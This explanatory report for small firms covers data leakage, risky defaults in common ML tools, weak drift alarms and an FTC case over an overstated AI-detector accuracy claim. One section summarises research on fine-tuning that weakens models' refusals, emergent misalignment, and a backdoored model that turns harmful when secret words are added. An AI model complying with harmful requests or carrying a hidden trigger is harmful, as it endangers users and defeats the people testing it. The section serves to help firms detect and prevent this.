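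A tool that reads only code cannot detect that a tag is added after the event or that two email addresses belong to one customer. A filter that blocked columns by name caught every leak in Bao and colleagues' tests, but it caught none once they renamed the columns. A check that used a record of when each column's information became available worked in all ten cases, whatever the names. The record could be a spreadsheet with one row per column, though the check depends on how accurately people fill it in.

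Another easy safeguard is to check models with very high scores for leakage, though an ordinary score is little evidence that there is none. *EDM-ARS* (2026), an agent system for education research, sends any model with an AUC above 95 for review. This rule would have missed leakage in four smaller models that Bao and colleagues tested, which scored between 80 and 86. It would also have raised false alarms on five of Sharma's eight datasets, where models scored above 95 without leakage.

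Software can also make the mistake harder to commit. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) presents a library that sets the test data aside and allows it to be scored only once. Users can still get around this limit by starting again with a new split, and the library cannot detect a column that already contains the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people who use it make fewer errors.

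Checklists cover questions that software cannot answer. *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, includes a short section on leakage. In it, researchers report whether every preparation and training step used only training data, how they handled duplicates and related records, and why each input is legitimate for the task. The completed version in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. The researchers explain, for instance, that they used only data from years 0 to 9 to predict outcomes in year 15. The heater firm could answer the same questions in an hour, and the third answer would expose the "engineer sent" tag.

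The evidence that checklists work is thin. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that their earlier form would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but they already knew what the errors were. They also accept that a form cannot stop anyone from giving false answers, and that others can verify the answers only if they can rerun the code. Roth argues that years of guides and checklists have not stopped leakage and that tools should enforce the rules instead. That is a fair point about the field as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the form helps a team that fills it in carefully.

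Unlike most researchers, a firm can test its model on new messages as they arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan note that limited release is among the most common advice for finding leakage in commercial systems. For a month, the heater firm's staff could judge every message before seeing the model's mark. Leakage could not inflate the result, because nobody would know the answers in advance. If the model found 160 of the month's 200 urgent complaints, the firm could estimate its recall at between about 74% and 85%.

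## What common tools do by default

A tool default is what a software tool does when the user changes no setting. The tool's makers choose it for all users, without knowing what any of them is building. In a firm with no specialist, nobody may ever look at the setting, so the default stays in effect. The heater firm's classifier will contain many such defaults, whether an employee writes the code or asks an AI agent to do it.

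| Tool | What happens if nobody intervenes | The change |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn 1.9, data split | A random quarter of the examples becomes the test set, however few urgent ones it contains | `stratify=y`, where y is the list of labels |
| scikit-learn 1.9, classifiers | The model flags a message only if its score is above 0.5 | Wrap the model in `FixedThresholdClassifier` and set a lower cut-off |
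| Keras, automatic validation split | The last rows of the file become the validation set | Pass chosen examples as `validation_data` |
| Hugging Face Transformers 5.11, training | Nobody sees how well the model performs during training | `eval_strategy="epoch"`, plus a function that calculates recall |
| Hugging Face Transformers 5.11, uploading | An uploaded model is public | `private_repo=True` |
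| Label Studio | One person labels each example | Raise "Annotations per task" |

### Splitting the data

scikit-learn is a free library that many people use to train small models. Its function for dividing data, described in scikit-learn's *train_test_split*, shuffles the examples and sets aside a quarter for testing. It takes no account of the labels. Suppose the heater firm labels 200 messages, four of them urgent. There is a 31% chance that none of the four lands in the test set, in which case the firm can't measure recall at all. With 1,000 messages and 20 urgent ones, the test set should get five, but about one time in five it gets either two or fewer or eight or more.

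The `stratify` setting keeps the share of urgent messages the same in the training and test sets. Scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains that the developers don't consider this a statistical improvement, and that they added it because a split with no rare cases leaves some measures undefined and can make the training code fail. Stratification also makes the parts of the data more alike, which hides some of the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. The heater firm's stratified test set will always contain five of the 20 urgent complaints, but a model that finds four of those five could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 38% to 96%. The firm should stratify, and then label more urgent complaints.

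The same function also makes a new random split each time it runs, unless the user sets `random_state` to a whole number. If an employee trains and saves a model on Monday, then reruns the script on Tuesday to test the saved model, about three in four of Tuesday's test messages will have been in Monday's training data. The result will look much too good.

The function also cannot keep all of one customer's messages on the same side of the split, and its developers direct users to `GroupShuffleSplit` for that. It can reserve the newest messages for testing if the file is in date order and the user sets `shuffle=False`, but then it cannot stratify. For the heater firm, a test on recent messages is probably more useful than one with an exact share of urgent messages.

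Keras, a library for training neural networks, has an option that automatically sets aside the last rows of the data for validation, before any shuffling. This is described in *Training & evaluation with the built-in methods* by François Chollet, who created Keras (fchollet, 2019). The guide gives no reason, but the choice suits data in date order, since the last rows are then the newest.

Keras's method of holding back validation data can go badly wrong with a sorted spreadsheet. Suppose someone at the heater firm sorts 1,000 messages alphabetically by label and asks Keras to hold back 20%. Keras holds back the last 200 rows, which include all 20 urgent messages because "not urgent" comes before "urgent". The model trains without any urgent messages, learns to flag nothing, and scores 90% on the validation set. If the employee sorts the other way, the validation set has no urgent messages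 and a model that flags nothing scores 100%.

A random split works when a firm's file is sorted by label, but gives misleading test results when the data change over time. The reverse is true of testing on the last rows. Neither default suits every firm, so the person who knows how the file was sorted has to choose.

### The cut-off at 0.5

Most classifiers give each message a score between 0 and 1, ideally the probability that the message is urgent. scikit-learn then flags the message if the score is above 0.5. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* calls this rule hard-coded and "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

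The rule does make sense in one situation. Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs m. Flagging a message that has probability p of being urgent is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of reading it:

p × m > (1 − p) × c

The best cut-off is c / (c + m), where c is how bad it is to read one extra message and m is how bad it is to miss a scorched plug. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 0.5, which produces the fewest mistakes overall. If missing a scorched plug is 49 times as bad as reading an extra message, the best cut-off is 0.02. The developers' example, for an insurance company, also gives a cut-off of about 0.02.

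The table shows how a model might score the heater firm's 10,000 monthly messages, assuming that its scores are accurate probabilities.

| Score | Messages | Urgent ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 |
| About 0.001 | 9,300 | 10 |

With the default cut-off, the model flags 100 messages a month and finds 90 of the 200 urgent complaints, a recall of 45%. With a cut-off of 0.02, the same model flags 700 and finds 190, a recall of 95%. The 600 extra messages in the priority pile take about two and a half hours a month to read, at 15 seconds each. Accuracy falls from 98.8% to 94.8%, but it is a misleading measure for rare cases.

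This default works badly for any firm looking for something rare, and the harm is greatest when the firm sees a recall of 45% and concludes that the model is useless. The quickest fix is to set a lower cut-off by hand. scikit-learn's `TunedThresholdClassifierCV` can also search for one. By default it maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of ordinary messages left unflagged. If the scores are accurate, this puts the cut-off at the share of urgent messages in the data. For the heater firm that is 2%, which treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms. This is reasonable if a false alarm takes 15 seconds to check. A firm that sent an engineer out for every flagged message would want a higher cut-off.

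The developers also warn against choosing the cut-off on the data that trained the model, because the model's scores on those messages tend to be overconfident. The tool avoids this by dividing the training data into five parts, unless the user tells it the model is already trained.

### Fine-tuning without a test

A firm that fine-tunes an open language model will often use the Trainer, the part of Hugging Face's Transformers library that runs the whole training process. According to the documentation for version 5.11.0, the default evaluation strategy is "no", so the Trainer does not evaluate the model during training. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.training_args* shows the same default in the 4.x versions.

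In Hugging Face's course for beginners, *Fine-tuning a model with the Trainer API* tells learners that they can leave nearly all the settings alone because the defaults "should work pretty well for a basic fine-tuning". It then explains that the training run won't show how well the model performs, even though the learner has given the Trainer a validation set.

Suppose the heater firm fine-tunes a model on 2,000 messages. By default, the Trainer handles eight messages at a time and goes through the data three times, which takes 750 steps. It reports the training loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels, every 500 steps, so the firm sees only one figure partway through. The loss is measured on the messages the model is learning from, so it can keep falling while the model merely memorises them.

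The default is reasonable because evaluation takes time on expensive hardware and Hugging Face can't know which measure matters to a given user. Users can change it by setting `eval_strategy` to "epoch", which evaluates the model after each pass through the data, and providing a short function that calculates the measure they need. Without the function, the Trainer prints only the loss. The course's example function calculates accuracy and F1, so the heater firm would have to replace them with recall.

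The Trainer can back up a model to Hugging Face's website as it trains. Uploading is off by default, but if the user turns it on, the model is public unless the firm's account has a private default. The Trainer then uploads a copy at every save, which by default is every 500 steps. Public sharing lets small firms find pre-trained models on the website, but a model fine-tuned on customers' emails may reproduce fragments of them. The firm has to set `private_repo` before the first upload, because the Trainer ignores the setting if the model's page already exists. After that, someone has to change the page's visibility on the website.

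### How many people label each example

Label Studio, a widely used labelling tool, has free and paid editions. Each task needs only one annotator unless a manager raises the number, according to *Project setup*, part of an earlier edition of its manual. The current manual, *Project settings* by HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, lists this setting under "Annotations per task". Many project settings are available only in the paid edition, according to the same manual.

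One annotator is a natural default for a tool that a single person may be trying out, and it takes the least time. At 15 seconds per message, labelling 1,000 messages once takes a little over four hours, and labelling them three times takes twelve and a half. But a firm that labels everything once has no inter-annotator agreement to measure, so it cannot discover that its rule about warm plugs is vague.

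Two other Label Studio defaults matter to firms that check their labels. According to Label Studio's *Project settings*, annotators see any labels a model has suggested while they work, though a manager might hide them to prevent bias. Showing suggestions is faster, but people tend to accept them. When a reviewer rejects a label in a new project, the current software doesn't send it back for correction unless the manager or reviewer chooses that option, so a small team may mistakenly assume that rejected labels have been corrected.

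Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose a different default for its labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth. AWS's *Annotation consolidation* lists three workers for each text or image and five for drawing boxes around objects. AWS wrote on its blog that it combines several answers because labels from a single worker are more likely to be poor. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. The gain is smaller if they share a misunderstanding.

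The better default, three opinions, was never ideal for a firm like the heater company. According to AWS's *Set up your workforce*, it is part of the option that sends work to a public pool of contractors, and the heater firm's messages contain personal details. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Without that default, a firm has to decide for itself to get three opinions.

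### Monitoring that starts only when someone sets it up

Cloud companies monitor how a model runs far more readily than what it answers. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces New observability capability For Inference Endpoints* (2026) describes a tool for generative models that tracks text generation speed, request wait times, the condition of the graphics processors and how the service scales.

AWS also has a service, Model Monitor, for checking a model's data and predictions, but new customers can't use it. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, published a June list of AWS changes that gives 30 July 2026 as the date when both Model Monitor and Clarify, a tool that checks models for bias, closed to new customers.

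It is reasonable for these tools to measure response time by default, because it means the same thing for every model and a cloud company can measure it without asking anyone. Whether an answer is right depends on the task, and finding out usually requires a person to label new examples. When Naveed and colleagues asked practitioners what monitoring tools should do better, the most common choice was automatic set-up, ahead of support for tracking a model's performance. Several practitioners wrote their own scripts because general tools didn't fit their field.

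### How drift alarms work and what they miss

Many firms have no fresh labels, so they use a drift alarm, which compares the data or the model's predictions in two periods. The firm picks a reference period, such as the month after release, and divides the values into groups, for instance "flagged" and "not flagged", or ten ranges of the model's score. It then calculates the share of messages in each group in the reference period and in the latest one. It combines the differences into one number and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold.

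A common choice of number is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to check credit scores. For each group it multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio, then adds up the results:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By custom, an index above 0.1 calls for a closer look and one above 0.2 for action, though practice varies.

Suppose the heater firm's model flags 2% of messages in the reference month and 1% in the latest. Flagged messages add (0.01 − 0.02) × ln(0.01 / 0.02) = 0.0069 to the index, and the others add (0.99 − 0.98) × ln(0.99 / 0.98) = 0.0001. The index is 0.007, about a fourteenth of the lower threshold, although the share of messages flagged has halved.

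| Flags per 10,000 messages | Index | Alarm at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 200 to 100 | 0.007 | No |
| Fall from 200 to 20 | 0.042 | No |
| Fall from 200 to 2 | 0.092 | No |
| Fall from 200 to 1 | 0.106 | Yes |
| Rise from 200 to 860 | 0.101 | Yes |
| Stay at 200, but on the wrong messages | 0 | No |

The model would have to stop flagging almost entirely before the lower alarm went off. If the model flagged nothing, the formula would need the logarithm of zero, so software usually substitutes a small number. With 0.0001 as the substitute, the index would be 0.106, and an alarm set at 0.2 would not go off.

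The population stability index is a poor fit for rare cases because it weights each group by its change in share, and a group that starts at 2% can lose at most two percentage points. Lenders designed the index for credit scores spread over many applicants, where a large shift in any part of the range involves many people.

The index is no better at detecting changes in inputs. If the share of messages that mention headaches, a possible sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, rises from 1 in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000 after the firm starts selling gas heaters, the index is only about 0.01.

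Naveed and colleagues also found practitioners using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. With 10,000 messages in each month, the gap must be about 1.9 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 1% of messages move from above the cut-off to below it and nothing else changes, the gap is one point, so this test misses the change too.

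A monthly count of flagged messages would catch it. If the share flagged is steady at 2%, chance moves the monthly total by about 14 either way, so a fall from 200 to 100 is about seven times the normal variation. The heater firm could ask for an alert whenever the monthly count falls outside roughly 160 to 240. The range should be wider, or based on the same month a year earlier, because more heaters fail in winter.

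Small firms can also suffer from the opposite fault. Even if nothing has changed, two samples of messages will differ a little, and the index will be above zero. With B groups and samples of n and m messages, chance alone produces an index of about:

(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

A firm that compares two samples of 200 messages, using ten groups of about equal size, should expect an index of 0.09 even with no drift. The index would exceed 0.1 in about a third of months. With 10,000 messages in each sample, the expected index falls to 0.002 and false alarms almost disappear. Applying fixed thresholds to small samples may explain some of the false alarms that respondents to Naveed and colleagues complained about.

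No index can detect the problem in the last row of the table. If the model starts flagging the wrong messages at the same rate as before, its predictions look unchanged in aggregate, and only someone who reads a sample of the messages will notice.

### Whether people change the defaults

There is little direct evidence on how many developers keep these settings, and even less on small firms. Indirect evidence suggests that many keep them. For example, one beginners' course tells learners to leave the defaults alone, and many people still run old software.

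According to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *scikit-learn*, the library's newest version, 1.9.1 of September 2026, made up 7.0% of downloads over a quarter. Version 1.6.1 made up 18.2%, and version 1.0.2, from 2021, made up 10.3%. The tools for setting a cut-off arrived in version 1.5, and at least one download in eight was of an earlier version. The figures include automatic downloads by testing systems, which may download the same old version thousands of times, so they don't measure the share of firms using each version. But they show that some users get a better default years after its release.

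Developers sometimes change a default because too few users follow their safety advice. PyTorch, the library that underlies most open language models, long warned users to open model files only from sources they trusted, since some files can run hidden code. In version 2.6, released in January 2025, its developers changed the standard loading method to accept only plain data and a short list of approved types. Some older files no longer load unless users explicitly indicate that they trust them. Hugging Face had already taken a similar step, and the 4.x versions of its Trainer save models in a safer format unless the user turns it off.

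A change that stops a file from loading produces an error message, so users notice at once. Changing scikit-learn's 0.5 cut-off would be harder, because it would alter the results of many existing programs without any message, including those whose owners have built their routines around the old value. The cut-off will therefore probably stay at 0.5, and a firm that wants a different one will have to set it.

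## Experiments on fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Developers of chat models train them to refuse dangerous requests and to warn people about risks. Fine-tuning can weaken these behaviours even if the firm's own examples are harmless. A firm that fine-tunes with Hugging Face's Trainer and adds a measure of recall will not see whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

Small models that work on tables or images, such as one that forecasts sales or marks a photographed part as faulty, have no refusals to lose. A language model that may only answer "urgent" or "not urgent" also poses little risk, as long as the software around it discards any other answer. The risk begins when a model writes text that people read. Suppose the heater firm fine-tunes an open chat model on its staff's old replies so that it can answer customers directly. The firm then has to check whether the new model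 still refuses to explain how to disable the switch that turns a heater off when it tips over.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

The first demonstration came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's paid service) and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, covering 11 kinds of use that the models' developers prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm.

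Fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, raised the share of answers with the worst harmfulness score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it slightly less. Deliberately harmful data had a much larger effect: fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost under 20 cents, raised its share to 88.8%.

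Both models are now old, but newer open ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most versions used LoRA, a method that takes less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training run used 1,600 harmless examples. They then sent every version 288 harmful requests and counted how often it complied. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusals, in 84 of the 138.

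The table shows five of the models, each fine-tuned with LoRA 15 times (five datasets, with three random starting points each).

| Model | Harmful requests it complied with before | Versions with weakened refusals | Compliance in those versions | Compliance in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% | 22–28% |
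| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% | 2–15% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% | 0.3–8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

The type of data mattered most. Across the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same maths problems. Different training settings or safety tests might explain the conflict, so a firm shouldn't assume that a narrow task is harmless.

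None of the five datasets came from a company. The heater firm's archive of replies is closest to Alpaca and Dolly, since nearly every reply gives the customer the help they asked for. Fine-tuning makes answers like those in the training data more likely, and training on such an archive does nothing to reinforce refusals.

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the model may no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but refuse less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the customer's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last position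 before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

Fine-tuning therefore seems to change how the model starts its answer more than its internal representation of the request. Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause, and their probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, even in the original models. But the result gives some hope that a repair can restore refusals without retraining the model to recognise dangerous requests.

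### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is an effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves or called for the end of humanity. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

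The original misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a second copy on secure code, to separate the effect of bad examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a friend's betrayal. For one model, the copy trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the friend with a gun.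 Another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10.

GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one run, and the remaining seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, did not show it. Most small firms that run their own model would choose one in this range.

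Small size does not protect models against other kinds of bad data, though. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them, including the small ones, became misaligned on the same test. Part of that result comes directly from the training task, because many of the test's 240 sentences concern safety and harm.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, avoided that overlap by removing test items on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved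 in different ways, so a single score can hide which behaviour a firm needs to worry about. However, they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can turn out differently.

Small differences in the training data also change the outcome. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one 5% subset of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another subset of the same size produced 20%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples likewise appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go back and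 forth between good and bad behaviour.

The experiments used thousands of examples, nearly all of them bad. Few small firms have data like this. The heater firm's archive, for example, might contain a few dozen replies with outdated or careless advice among thousands of sound ones.

Some businesses need bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest using a model that produces convincing but wrong medical advice to test students, and a small training company might well want one. For other firms, weaker refusals are the more likely problem.

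### What cheap countermeasures achieved

Qi and colleagues added published safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the Alpaca data they used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 examples, the share of answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more than a few hundred brought no clear gain, and the model was still about four times as likely to give the worst answers as before fine-tuning. But the examples take almost no effort to add, and the heater firm could write some of its own about bypassing safety switches. Too many refusals might teach the model to turn away ordinary customers, so the firm should also test the model on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to put out a heater fire.

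A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Keeping the original one, as firms are often advised to do, is not enough to prevent fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt for fine-tuning and for both safety tests, and refusals still weakened. They did not compare this with dropping or changing the prompt, so their experiment cannot show how much keeping it helps. The models' scores before fine-tuning varied with the prompt, so a firm that tests the old model with one prompt and the new model with another cannot tell what caused a difference.

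In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a higher learning rate (how far each step changes the model) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety behaviour more. The smallest batch they tried was 16, and the default in Hugging Face's Trainer is eight. Cao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's parameters, weakened refusals more than LoRA did. On the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. LoRA is also cheaper, so a small firm has little reason to fully fine-tune a chat model unless LoRA performs badly on its task.

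Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment. They saved a copy of each model every five steps and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that had produced misalignment, this copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. When the training data was medical advice, stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. For GPT-4o, which they could tune only through OpenAI's service, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

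Stopping training early looks less useful against weakened refusals, because refusals start to weaken sooner. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 points over the whole of training, and nine of those points came in the first eighth.

Adding harmless examples to harmful training data can hide the misalignment it causes. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 recipes, in which dangerous ingredients appeared only in recipes for one type of dish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they did when a question contained cues related to the dangerous recipes. A firm should therefore include questions close to its own training data in any safety test.

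The most useful countermeasure for a small firm is to run the same safety test before and after fine-tuning, since this shows whether the other countermeasures worked. The firm collects perhaps 100 requests that the model should refuse, some from public test sets and some about the firm's own products. It sends them to the original model and the fine-tuned one, with the same system prompt and settings, and counts the harmful answers. Reading 200 answers at half a minute each takes under two hours.

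A test with too few harmful requests can miss failures. If the fine-tuned model helps with 5% of harmful requests, a test with 20 would find no failure about one time in three, while a test with 100 would almost always find at least one. Qi and colleagues found that malware, fraud and economic harm were among the categories where refusals weakened most consistently, so those areas deserve extra requests.

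Testing one version of a model doesn't show that later versions are safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprising variation in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Cao and colleagues' three runs of the same model on the same data differed by a median of five points, and by as many as 26. The heater firm has to test the exact copy it will use, and repeat the test each time it retrains.

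The test also won't catch a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but the rate rose to 63.3% when the requests ended with a few secret words. This matters to firms that download models fine-tuned by somebody else.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing a fine-tuned model by copying in the pattern behind refusals from the original model's parameters. *DataShield* (2026) screens harmless training data for the examples most likely to weaken refusals. Both methods need someone who can work with a model's internals, so a firm without a specialist will find it easier to add a filter that checks answers before customers see them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends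 the company's free moderation service. AWS sells a filter that works with any model and, by its own account, blocks up to 88% of harmful content. When Qi and colleagues tried OpenAI's tool in 2023, it flagged only 21 of 100 harmful answers, though it has probably improved since. Using a hosted filter also sends customers' conversations to another company.

### What hosted services check

A firm that fine-tunes through a large provider gets some of these tests automatically. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was its most advanced tunable model, describes one check on the training data and another on simulated conversations with the finished model.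 Microsoft's customers cannot change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Open model that the firm runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Yes | Yes, in four categories of harm | Only if the firm does it |
| Safety test after fine-tuning | 13 categories | Four categories | Only if the firm does it |
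| Power to block a failing model | OpenAI | Microsoft | The firm |
| Filter on live answers | Free tool that the firm can add | On by default | Only if the firm adds one |

The providers don't present these checks as sufficient. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well, and a general test won't include questions about disabling a heater's safety switch. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for the content they generate on Amazon's hosting service, although AWS may scan for abuse. Microsoft offers open models from Hugging Face on its own platform but has not evaluated them, so a firm can rent a model from a large provider without getting the safety testing it might expect.

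The checks also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a classifier that Microsoft's service refused to train because 70 of its examples contained violence, although the classifier needed those examples to do its job. A customer on OpenAI's forum wrote in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed the check although an earlier one, tuned on the same harmless dataset with the same settings, had passed. The reply was that OpenAI had released a fix. Another customer reported in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* that the check itself had crashed in three runs. These are individual complaints and don't show how often the checks go wrong, but a firm with a deadline should allow time for a rejected job.

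Fine-tuning through a provider is becoming less available. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on, and it will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Microsoft was still promoting its fine-tuning service in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), and Google Cloud has a guide called *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

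Some of OpenAI's customers will probably move to open models. They will gain control over their data and when to retire a model, but nobody will stop them from releasing a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *Model optimization* advises writing tests and improving the prompt before fine-tuning, since a good prompt may be enough. This order is also safer for a small firm, because changing the prompt doesn't alter the model's parameters or the refusals its developers trained into them.

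## Regulators' case files

A regulator investigating a firm can demand internal messages, software settings and old test results, which interviewers and survey researchers almost never see. Its files are therefore some of the most detailed accounts of how individual firms built and checked their models. But in all three cases here, the firm settled before any court ruled on the facts, so the files record what the regulator alleged and what the firm agreed to do. Two of the cases come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, and the third from the attorney general of Massachusetts.

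### Workado's borrowed accuracy figure

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sells tools for writing marketing copy. One of them, the AI Content Detector, colours each sentence red, orange or green by how much it reads like AI-written text. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. Workado advertised on its website that the detector could tell human from AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy, and that its training data included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

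According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado did not build, train or fine-tune the model it used. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it on Hugging Face. They had trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The FTC alleges that Workado took its 98.3% from the students' test on academic text. Their Hugging Face page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives 98.2% for this version and labels the result "in-domain", meaning the test used the same kind of text as the training. The students had also tested the model on other kinds of text and published the results online. In those tests, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts, compared with 99.7% of the ChatGPT abstracts.

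Readers can check the FTC's account of where the model came from on the students' public page. The FTC is the only source for the allegation that Workado ran no test of its own, which only the company's files could confirm.

On non-academic text, the detector's accuracy was 74.5% and its recall, the share of AI-written text it caught, was 53.2%. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the accuracy on general text, and a senior official said the product did no better than a coin toss. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If half of the students' test texts were AI-written, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, and most of its errors were AI-written texts it missed. Even so, its flags would often be wrong. In a batch of 100 articles, ten of them AI-written, it would flag about five of the ten and about four of the other 90.

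Workado's staff could have exposed the problem with a short test, by asking ChatGPT for 20 pieces of marketing copy and running them through the detector. A detector that catches 98.3% of AI-written text will flag at least 18 of the 20 more than 99% of the time. One that catches 53.2% will flag about 11 on average, and will flag 18 or more less than once in a thousand tries. Measuring false alarms takes more texts, because a detector that wrongly flags 4% of human writing would flag none of 20 human pieces about two times in five.

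This test would also have measured the detector's recall on marketing copy, which could have been higher or lower than the 53.2% in the FTC's evidence. That figure probably comes from introductions to Wikipedia articles and imitations of them by GPT-3, an older model, because the students' only other texts were research abstracts. The FTC's case doesn't depend on the exact figure, since an advertiser must have its evidence before it makes a claim, and the FTC alleges that Workado had none for the texts its customers submitted.

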